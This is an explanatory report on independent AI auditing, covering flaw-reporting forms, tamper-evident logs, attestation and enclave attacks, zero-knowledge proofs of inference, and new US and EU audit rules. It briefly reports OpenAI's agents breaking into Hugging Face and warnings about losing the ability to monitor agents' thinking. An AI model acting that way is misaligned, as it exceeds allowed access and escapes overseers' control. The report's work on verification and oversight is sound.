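Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told a 2024 workshop that testers of ordinary software know whom to tell about a flaw and when. But he described his own process for AI as "write research paper, upload to arXiv", according to the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker. A flaw in a model can affect every company that builds on it, and one jailbreak may work on several developers' models. In those cases no single company can fix the problem, so telling only the product's maker isn't enough.

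In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Nine systems allowed public disclosure, but only three accepted anonymous reports: those run by Anthropic, the AI Incident Database and CERT, which coordinates reports of software flaws. Only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on sexual images of children. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

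Their answer is an open-source reporting form. It follows a 2025 proposal, by some of the same researchers, to accept every kind of flaw, including those unrelated to security. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third stops the normal process and directs the person to the proper authorities. Other reports need only six answers, and the form can send one report to several developers, agencies and databases at once. A tester can also create and download a report without giving a name.

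This would save a tester working alone a lot of paperwork. FLARE-AI's developers tried early versions with security researchers, but they haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also acknowledge that a better form doesn't settle who is liable. A tester who reports a flaw to a company is still admitting to any breach of its terms, so anonymity matters more while there is no safe harbour.

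### Data access in the European Union

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to share data for research on risks such as illegal content and threats to elections. This legal requirement is stronger than a company's promise, but it serves a different purpose. Researchers can get access to the data by two routes, which have different conditions.

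The first covers data that the public can't see, such as how a platform's recommendation system spreads a video. A national regulator must approve the researcher, who has to belong to a university or another body whose main purpose is research, and which works without profit, reinvests its profits or serves an officially recognised public mission. A person working alone can't qualify, so the practical way in is to join a university's project and have its researchers apply.

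The second route covers data that anyone can see on the platform, and applicants need not belong to a research organisation. They must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose who pays for the research, keep the data secure and show that they need it. An unpaid builder counting AI-generated scam advertisements could meet these conditions, but one who hopes to sell the resulting tool might not.

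Neither route permits anyone to test a model. The duty applies to services that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines, so it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot's service is one of them. Even then, Article 40 deals with access to data, so a tester who wanted to jailbreak the chatbot would still depend on the company's terms.

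## Can cryptography and secure hardware prove claims about a deployed system?

Besides letting outsiders test its product, a company can give them evidence to check, so they don't have to take its word for everything. It can keep records that nobody can secretly change, sign statements about which model it tested, run the model on a chip that reports what software it has loaded, or attach a mathematical proof to each answer.

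### Tamper-evident logs

In a hash chain, the software hashes each new entry together with the previous hash and stores the result. If *E*ₙ is entry number *n* and *H*ₙ is its stored hash, then:

*H*ₙ = hash(*H*ₙ₋₁, *E*ₙ)

An auditor who has saved the hash of entry 1,000 can detect a later change to any entry up to that point, even if the operator rebuilds the chain.

Checking a chain is slow. To confirm that entry 400 is genuine, the auditor has to recompute 601 hashes and read every entry from 400 to 1,000, which may include other people's conversations. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids both problems. The software hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, is left.

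Take a log with eight entries, A to H, whose root the auditor already has. To prove that C is in the log, the operator hands over C and three hashes:

1. The hash of D. The auditor hashes C, joins it to this and hashes the pair, which gives the hash for CD.
2. The hash for AB. Joining and hashing again gives the hash for ABCD.
3. The hash for EFGH. One more round gives the root.

If the result matches the root, C is in the log and unaltered.

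Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so proving that one record is among about a million (2^20) takes 20 hashes. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 640 bytes, about as much as a hundred words of text. For a billion records it would be 960 bytes.

The web already relies on logs like this. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's site presents a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. If an authority gives a certificate to an impostor, the impostor can pose as the bank. In a system called Certificate Transparency, public logs record certificates in Merkle trees, and the bank can search the logs for certificates it never requested. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar logs for AI agents, reports that Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates.

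The operator of a certificate log regularly signs and publishes its current root. It can supply a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. A dishonest operator could show different roots to different people, so those monitoring the log need to compare the roots they receive. An independent builder could monitor a company's AI log by saving each root, checking it against the previous one and publishing any mismatch.

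Tamper-evident logging takes few computing resources. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports a Merkle log that handled more than 130,000 entries a second in under 5 MB of memory. One person can build such a log, as Aydogan did with VAOL, which combines a hash chain with Merkle trees in the format that Certificate Transparency uses.

### Missing and false entries

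A hash-chained log can be unaltered and still be incomplete or false, because the operator decides what goes in. Suppose a health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the operator's software never records the conversation. The chain links the conversation before it to the one after it, and every check passes. The operator could also record a harmless answer in place of the real one, and the hashes would show only that the false entry hadn't changed since it was recorded.

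Hashing protects the entries written before someone dishonest takes control, but not the later ones. *Agent Flight Recorder* gives the example of Amazon's CloudTrail, which protects its customers' logs with hashes but requires them to trust Amazon. That protection is little use to a customer in a dispute with Amazon. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a signed log of AI policy decisions and presents it only as local evidence.

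Certificate Transparency partly solves the problem of missing entries. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to include it, so an authority gains little by keeping a certificate out of the logs. An AI company could similarly give customers a signed receipt for every conversation. A customer whose receipt has no matching entry could then prove the omission.

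Testers could use these receipts to look for gaps. If the operator leaves out 1% of conversations at random, a tester who looks up 300 of their own has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The chance is much lower if the operator recognises testers, or leaves out only the conversations that went badly. Customers can also compare an entry with their own copy of the conversation, but can't check entries about internal events, such as a claim that an employee reviewed the answer.

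### Signed provenance

A signature can tie the model in use to the model that someone tested. It works as follows:

1. An evaluator hashes the model file and then tests the model.
2. The evaluator signs a statement containing the file's hash, the version of the test and the result.
3. Before the operator's software puts a model into service, it hashes the file and looks for a signed statement with the same hash. If it finds none, it refuses to load the model.

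Another of Aydogan's tools does this by extending two open-source systems to AI models. Sigstore links signatures to verified identities and records them in a public log, and SLSA is a standard for describing how software was built.

A matching hash proves that the file is exactly the one the evaluator vouched for. A computer that hashes 1 GB a second can check a 400 GB model in less than seven minutes. One person can build the software, but it's harder to get others to trust the signature.

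The signature doesn't show that the test was any good or which model customers get. The operator's computers do the final check, so an operator could check the approved file and then serve a different one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version of this called fairwashing, in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and gives customers a biased one.

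A hash of the weights covers only part of a deployed system. The operator could rewrite the chatbot's hidden instructions or switch off a filter, and the hash would still match. The signed statement can include hashes of these parts, but then every small edit to the instructions needs a new signature and perhaps a new test. Compressing the model also changes its hash, so an honest operator who tests the full model but serves a quantized copy would fail the check.

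### Remote attestation

Some processors can run software in a secure enclave, a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or alter it. Engineers also call it a trusted execution environment. Remote attestation is a signed statement from such a chip about which software it is running. The process has five steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
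2. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software that it loads. These hashes are called measurements.
3. An outsider sends a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old statement.
4. The chip signs the measurements and the random number.
5. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the measurements with those of software that people have inspected.

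If the chip is sound, remote attestation proves what software the machine started with. It doesn't prove that the software is free of bugs, and it identifies the model only if the measurements or the signed statement include a hash of the weights. It also doesn't cover requests that the operator sends to an ordinary server, so customers need to check their own connections.

Apple built such a check into its devices with Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a device sends data only to servers whose measurements appear in a public, append-only log. Apple promised to publish the software within 90 days of adding it to the log, and its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone study the system. The system is meant to show that Apple can't see or keep users'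 data, so it isn't evidence that the model behaves well.

*PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, says that Apple's Private Cloud Compute offered users limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys", so users relied on Apple's own chips to verify Apple's servers. In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Nvidia and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that components that could leak users' data now need attestation from at least two independent suppliers. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust.

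Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to link a test result to the model that customers later use. Their design has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** An enclave loads the developer's encrypted model, compresses it if necessary, and publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the two versions. An honest operator can then serve a compressed model without breaking the link.
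2. **Audit.** A fresh enclave loads the model from the developer and the encrypted test from the auditor, so neither has to show its files to the other. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data.
3. **Use.** An enclave loads the model for customers and checks its hash. It returns each answer with a signed statement covering the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

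The paper's prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on Amazon's enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for an ordinary setup on a graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics chip. The paper's summary gives a lower figure, 21.7 times, but that matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. Switching from a graphics chip to an ordinary processor therefore multiplied the cost by about 22, and adding the enclave slightly more than doubled it again.

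Newer graphics chips have their own protected mode. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with the protection on and off. The protection slowed well-configured systems by about 1–3% and standard software setups by 30–40%. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they didn't test whether the protection holds. Still, speed is no longer a strong objection for a provider with the latest chips.

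An independent evaluator can't build a secure chip but can rent one. By running a public test program in an enclave, even an unknown evaluator can show that the published score came from that program and that model, which readers would otherwise have to take on trust. An independent could also write software for checking other people's attestations. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes such checks for an agency that uses AI to score grant applications. Applicants could confirm that the approved model and scoring rules were loaded, that the system scored the file they submitted, and that nobody changed the output afterwards.

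### Attacks on secure chips

Anyone who steals a chip's signing key can forge its attestations. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted such a key in *TEE.fail* with less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. They placed a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard and recorded the encrypted traffic. Current server chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so repeated patterns revealed enough to work out the key. The Intel machine they attacked was fully up to date and had trusted status.

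With the key, they could forge an Intel attestation for software running with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer. An attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, but the attack then takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, and Intel says it can't fix current chips with an update.

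*TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack because somebody has to install the device. Guards help against outside attackers, but a provider that owns the data centre can open its own machines. Attestation is therefore more convincing when the provider rents its computers from a separate cloud company that would gain nothing from a false attestation. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting to properties of large AI models, leaves physical attacks out of scope.

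Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only method for extracting a root secret that attestation relies on in AMD's EPYC Milan server chips.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only particular processors known to be in secure places. Apple now keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the Google hardware it uses, which serves a similar purpose. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from several makers, so that readers can choose which to trust. But this puts the confidential model and test on more machines, and one compromised chip could leak them.

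### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A provider can use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, while keeping the weights secret:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that won't match any others.
2. It runs the model on the customer's prompt and records all the intermediate results.
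3. It turns the run into equations between whole numbers. For operations that are awkward to write this way, it shows that each input and output appears in a fixed table.
4. It commits to the intermediate results and proves that the equations hold, using random challenges that it couldn't have predicted. Extra random numbers hide the weights.
5. The customer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the prompt and the answer.

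The random challenges let a customer check a large calculation without repeating it. Suppose the provider has to sort the numbers 8, 3, 5 and show that it hasn't replaced any of them. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses a method that picks a random number *z*, subtracts each number on the list from *z*, and multiplies the results. An honest sort doesn't change the product. If the provider cheats and returns 3, 6, 7, then with *z* = 10 the original list gives 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 and the false list gives 7 × 4 × 3 = 84. These two lists give the same product only when *z* = 3. If *z* can be any of two billion values, the false list has a one in two billion chance of passing the check.

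Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how a method called sumcheck reduces checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds of challenge and reply. A sum of about a million terms needs 20 rounds, though the provider still has to work through all the terms. The provider must also commit to every intermediate result and do exact arithmetic on chips designed for approximate arithmetic, which adds to the computation.

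Proving has become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that took about 44 minutes to prove each token from a model with 7 billion parameters. Wang designed a version of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, whose answers a provider could prove, but timed only some of its parts, one of which took more than five hours.

The table compares systems that handle longer texts. Xia and colleagues report the figures for zkLLM and for Attestable, a company's product. The VerInf figure comes from Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), and the FlashProve figure from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes the remaining system. The teams used different models and settings, so only large differences in the figures are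 meaningful.

| System | Model | Seconds to prove 1,000 tokens | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 392 | Committing to the weights took a further 986 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 51,480 | Figure reported by Anthropic |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 19 | The company hasn't published its code |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 9 | Uses only about 17 billion parameters per token |
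| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 23 | Doesn't hide the weights |

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Preparing a model takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One person with an ordinary computer can practically check the proofs. The customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once and an 18.8 MB proof for each request, which takes about 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread. Checking 300 requests would take 5.6 GB of downloads and an hour and three quarters of processing. Most of the burden falls on the provider, because proving takes 72 to 94 times as much graphics-chip time as processing the same text.

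### What a valid proof leaves out

Both Sable and FlashProve prove answers from an integer version of the model, because the rounding in ordinary AI arithmetic can vary from run to run. According to Solberg, Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time, though its versions of two other models scored within two points of the originals on two standard tests. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, with FlashProve, none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the integer model's first choice at every position. A provider would therefore have to serve the integer version to customers, or the proof wouldn't cover the reply they received.

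FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. By default, each proof checks one token, and an optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. Solberg adds that FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that most chatbots make between likely words, and that a reply someone has cut short still passes the check as a shorter reply.

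Sable covers these cases, and can prove whole replies in texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model, so Sable is suitable only for open-weight models.

Proofs of this kind don't show that the model is safe or that anyone tested it. To show testing, an evaluator has to sign a test result for the same fingerprint, or the provider has to prove the result as well. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a secret model achieves a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, who could be an independent evaluator with no access to the weights. Xia and colleagues report that its proving time for one 512-token input is 131 seconds with a 13-billion-parameter model, and that figure covers only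 some of the model's operations.

One skilled person can build a prover. Solberg is Sable's only author, though he works for a company, MoonMath.ai, and Wang used a single workstation. Making sure a prover is correct is much harder. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but warns that the paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match. Somebody has to compare them by hand, and a specialist working alone could do some of that.

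### Cheaper proofs with weaker guarantees

Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the computation by checking only a small sample of the calculation. The provider uses a Merkle tree to commit to the output of every neuron, the units that make up a model. The customer picks one neuron in the final layer and asks for its output and the outputs of the neurons that feed into it. If these outputs are consistent with the true weights, the customer moves to one of the feeding neurons and repeats the check, continuing back to the prompt.

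The researchers first checked neurons chosen at random from the whole model, which often missed a substitute model because the differences tended to appear only in the later layers. Following a path back from the answer caught every substitute they tried that behaved very differently from the claimed model. Proving takes milliseconds, but the method may miss a model that is only slightly different, and it reveals some information about the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies cryptographic proofs to a sample of a model's layers. It was tested on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only in a single run.

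### What would make a provider take part?

All four techniques need the provider's help, because it has to write the log, load the signed model, switch on the chip's protection or generate the proofs. If it refuses, an outsider has to rely on statistical tests of the system's answers. Some providers will also be reluctant to commit to a fixed model because they change their models often, sometimes for good reasons.

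A proof may help an honest provider gain customers. Without one, a small company that sells access to open-weight models can't easily show that it's more honest than a cheaper rival. The same applies to platforms that resell many developers' models. Evidence can also protect a provider in a dispute. For example, Schnabl and colleagues write that a self-driving car company could show a court that the software in the car at the time of an accident had passed an audit. They also think developers may agree to more testing if it doesn't expose their weights.

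Penalties could also deter cheating, if someone can enforce them. Suppose a provider saves one cent per request by using a cheaper model, an auditor checks one request in 1,000, and each check catches the substitution 90% of the time. Cheating then costs more than it saves if the penalty for each caught request is above about $11.11, because the expected penalty per request is 0.001 × 0.9 × $11.11, or about one cent. A contract could set such a penalty, but the provider would have to agree to the checks.

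Sampling would also reduce the computing costs of proofs. A provider could record every answer in a Merkle tree and publish the root, and an auditor could then ask for proofs of randomly chosen answers. If the provider proved one answer in 1,000, FlashProve's overhead would add only about 7–9% to its computing costs. The auditor would receive 1,000 proofs for a million requests. If the provider had used a different model for 1% of the answers, the chance of the auditor missing all of them would be about one in 23,000. A person working alone could do this audit, because it requires no access to the weights and no expensive hardware.

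The tools aren't ready to prove claims about deployed systems yet. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing a TechCrunch report, says that neither Anthropic nor any other lab currently plans to adopt FlashProve. Ticong notes that Anthropic's code repository labels it an unmaintained research project. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, would remove the limit on requests per commitment but would need about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or 12.8 terabytes for a 400-billion-parameter model.

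Certificate Transparency spread because browsers refused certificates that weren't publicly logged, and Apple's devices refuse servers that can't produce the right attestation. Nobody yet has that kind of power over the companies that sell chatbots. A bank or government department that buys a lot of AI services might gain some by refusing to pay for answers without evidence. An independent builder could write the program that checks the evidence and rejects those answers, though the buyer would probably need an outside security review before relying on it.

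## Do the new auditing rules leave room for independent builders?

Governments demanded more outside checks on AI companies in 2026, which could give independent builders the customers they lack. By December, three American states had passed laws on outside audits, Congress had a bill for national ones, and six large companies had promised the White House they would hire auditors. The rules differ on who may do the audits.

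### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team would check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor would assess both the monitoring and the internal checks, and a committee of the company's board would oversee the whole process.

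The companies agreed with the White House on 3 December to hire the external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor who starts on time may therefore have no agreed standards to audit against for the first month.

NPR quotes the Accord as calling for "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and Crowell & Moring's summary lists no requirements for skill, security or insurance. A company could apparently keep its promise by hiring one person. But with less than a month left, the six companies will almost certainly choose organisations they already know.

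Anthropic has already chosen the consulting firm Accenture, announcing in September that Accenture's evaluators would work inside the company with access like an employee's. NPR calls this the field's first embedded partnership. Accenture also has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press releases. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and was "committed to embedding" them, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

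Embedding suits people working alone badly, because one person can't sit inside several companies at once.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who can explain the material under review. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records for that investigation.

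Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He says "talking to METR was my job" and believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

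OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in an open letter. It also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the letter's requests, including continued work with outside evaluators, but declined to discuss the individual cases in detail.

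Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. The accounts may be partly compatible, because someone whose job is to talk to evaluators could unintentionally break a confidentiality rule. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but they didn't have OpenAI's evidence.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees have grounds to be more careful about what they tell outsiders. The three researchers warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. Informal conversations with independent builders are likely to stop first, because no contract states what employees may share in them, whereas an evaluation firm can ask for one.

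### Who may audit in California

California has gone furthest in deciding who counts as an auditor. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which creates a voluntary higher tier.

The laws apply to a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. One person can be an auditor, because the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an AI auditor as "a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit, or corporation" that conducts such an audit on behalf of a third party.

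From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. The requirements are mostly paperwork. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an auditor has to provide:

- contact details and a description of its services
- the California laws it audits against
- any certifications it holds
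- a written procedure that refers to recognised standards

It must also keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The state will charge an annual fee, but the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) doesn't give the amount or mention compulsory insurance.

The independence rules could cause independent builders more trouble. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work, so a builder who sold a company its logging system probably couldn't audit that system later. They also can't seek a job with a company while auditing it. Accountants licensed in California who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence requirements, so they may face less new paperwork than a programmer working alone.

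Much of what independent builders do seems to fall outside the law. Someone who counts a chatbot's racist answers for a newspaper, for example, isn't auditing the company's controls. But SB 813's definition doesn't make clear whether a builder who sells software that checks a company's code against a California statute is conducting an audit or only selling a tool to the auditor.

SB 813's higher tier is for independent verification organisations, which the state will recognise as experts in assessing AI risks. The state must consider whether an applicant employs or "otherwise" engages people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. So a person working alone could perhaps meet the expertise test by hiring specialists for particular jobs. An organisation can lose its status for poor cybersecurity. The assessed company may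 pay for the work, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

An order that Newsom signed on 18 September requires the state to publish the full criteria by 1 May 2027. It also brought the register forward to 2027, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the register's deadline.

Neither law requires a company to buy an audit. SB 813 offers a modest incentive to get one, because a company sued over harm from its AI can cite the audit in court, and the court must treat it as relevant but not conclusive. The software trade group BSA called a state framework for verification organisations premature even after legislators had dropped a proposed state commission and made clear that audits were optional.

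California did pass one mandate that autumn, SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. There are probably more of these companies than there are developers of the most advanced models, and some are much smaller, so they are more plausible clients for a small team. However, an auditor who checks them against California law would probably have to register.

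### Illinois, New York and Congress

Illinois passed the first state law to require annual outside audits of companies that develop the most powerful models. From 2028 it will apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that auditors must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of such models and no financial conflicts. Auditors must assess the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the Act. New York's law requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough to qualify, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

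An independent with a strong record of testing advanced models might meet the Illinois expertise test, but auditing the controls of a company with thousands of employees every year would be harder. TechNet, a group of technology executives, complained that the law makes private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations". If the complaint is right, companies and regulators will probably prefer well-known auditors.

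The Illinois law may help people who never conduct an audit. Developers must publish a redacted report and a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving them. Someone who runs a scorecard could compare each report with the company's promises and the previous year's audit.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Large developers would undergo an independent compliance audit every year, according to the section-by-section summary from Trahan's office (2026). The outside verifiers would need licences, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. In a forerunner from June, described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have issued the licences.

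For a person working alone, the licence conditions would matter more than the audit requirement. According to Jay Obernolte's office, the bill would also set a single national auditing standard. Registration in California might therefore be of little use in audits of the largest developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as in committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

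### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. NPR describes outside evaluation under the Act as recommended but not required.

The code's safety chapter goes further, committing companies that sign it to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society widely. There are exceptions, including one for companies that search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing, experience testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. One person could meet all these conditions for a narrow subject such as hacking, although the security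 condition may require equipment and procedures that few people have at home.

The chapter also asks companies to give some outside evaluators free access to models after release, and not to retaliate against them for good-faith testing. These terms are closer to what an independent needs than a contract to test an unreleased model in a week or two.

### The four assurance levels

An auditor's job also depends on how certain the audit needs to be. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and colleagues, proposed four AI Assurance Levels. The paper describes its cost estimates as highly uncertain.

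| Level | Length | Access | Auditor | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on or off, plus some internal documents and interviews | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of training and test logs, safety documents, staff in several departments | Accredited organisations | $1 million or more |
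| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, continuous monitoring, any employee or decision | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Accredited lead auditors, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

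A level 1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. It might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks whether the company followed its release rules. A level 3 audit should detect most concealment, and a level 4 audit should detect it even when the company is determined to deceive its auditors.

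Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January, they thought that only level 1 was achievable immediately and that level 4 might be possible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

An ordinary customer can't do even a level 1 audit, because customers can't switch off the filters or compare unreleased versions. A level 1 audit also costs at least seven times what the average Manifund project received in 2026, so a grant is unlikely to pay for one.

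The higher levels cover whole companies because an audit of one product can be accurate and still mislead. An auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot behaves well while employees use a riskier model internally. One person can examine a chatbot thoroughly, but not every model, computer and decision in the company.

The proposed independence rules are also difficult for small businesses. Auditors in other fields often have to keep any single client below 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies that signed the Accord would get at least a sixth of their income (about 17%) from the largest one. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest AI may need a higher limit.

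### Certifying the auditors

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning the policies and procedures a company uses to control its AI. It builds on a general standard for certification bodies that requires someone other than the auditors to make the final decision on a certificate, so one person can't certify companies alone. An independent builder could still work on audits for a larger certifier or help companies prepare for them.

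The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is a professional body that aims to set standards for people who audit algorithms. Membership in such a body could help an unknown auditor look more credible, and California's register will list the certifications that auditors hold. But neither the state laws nor the Accord requires auditors to be members.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, focuses on the conditions of each evaluation. Under its AEF-1 standard, evaluators should disclose their access, any limits on publication and any conflicts of interest, and their payment mustn't depend on the result. Several evaluation organisations have adopted the standard voluntarily. A solo evaluator can publish the same disclosures for almost nothing, and readers can check at least some of them, but the disclosures reveal little about the evaluator's competence.

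Brundage and colleagues propose a fourth scheme, with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialist certificates in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited jobs on audits, such as technical analysis. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics, including graduate students, to find more auditors quickly. Equally skilled people outside universities could be overlooked unless the scheme also recruits through open tests.

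### What New York City's audit law achieved

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023 under Local Law 144, which provides some of the best evidence on what a mandate does. An employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, using the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no pass mark.

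The city's rules leave plenty of room for individuals. An independent auditor is any person or group that is capable of objective and impartial judgement, didn't help build or use the tool, and has no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Auditors don't have to pass an examination or hold a licence.

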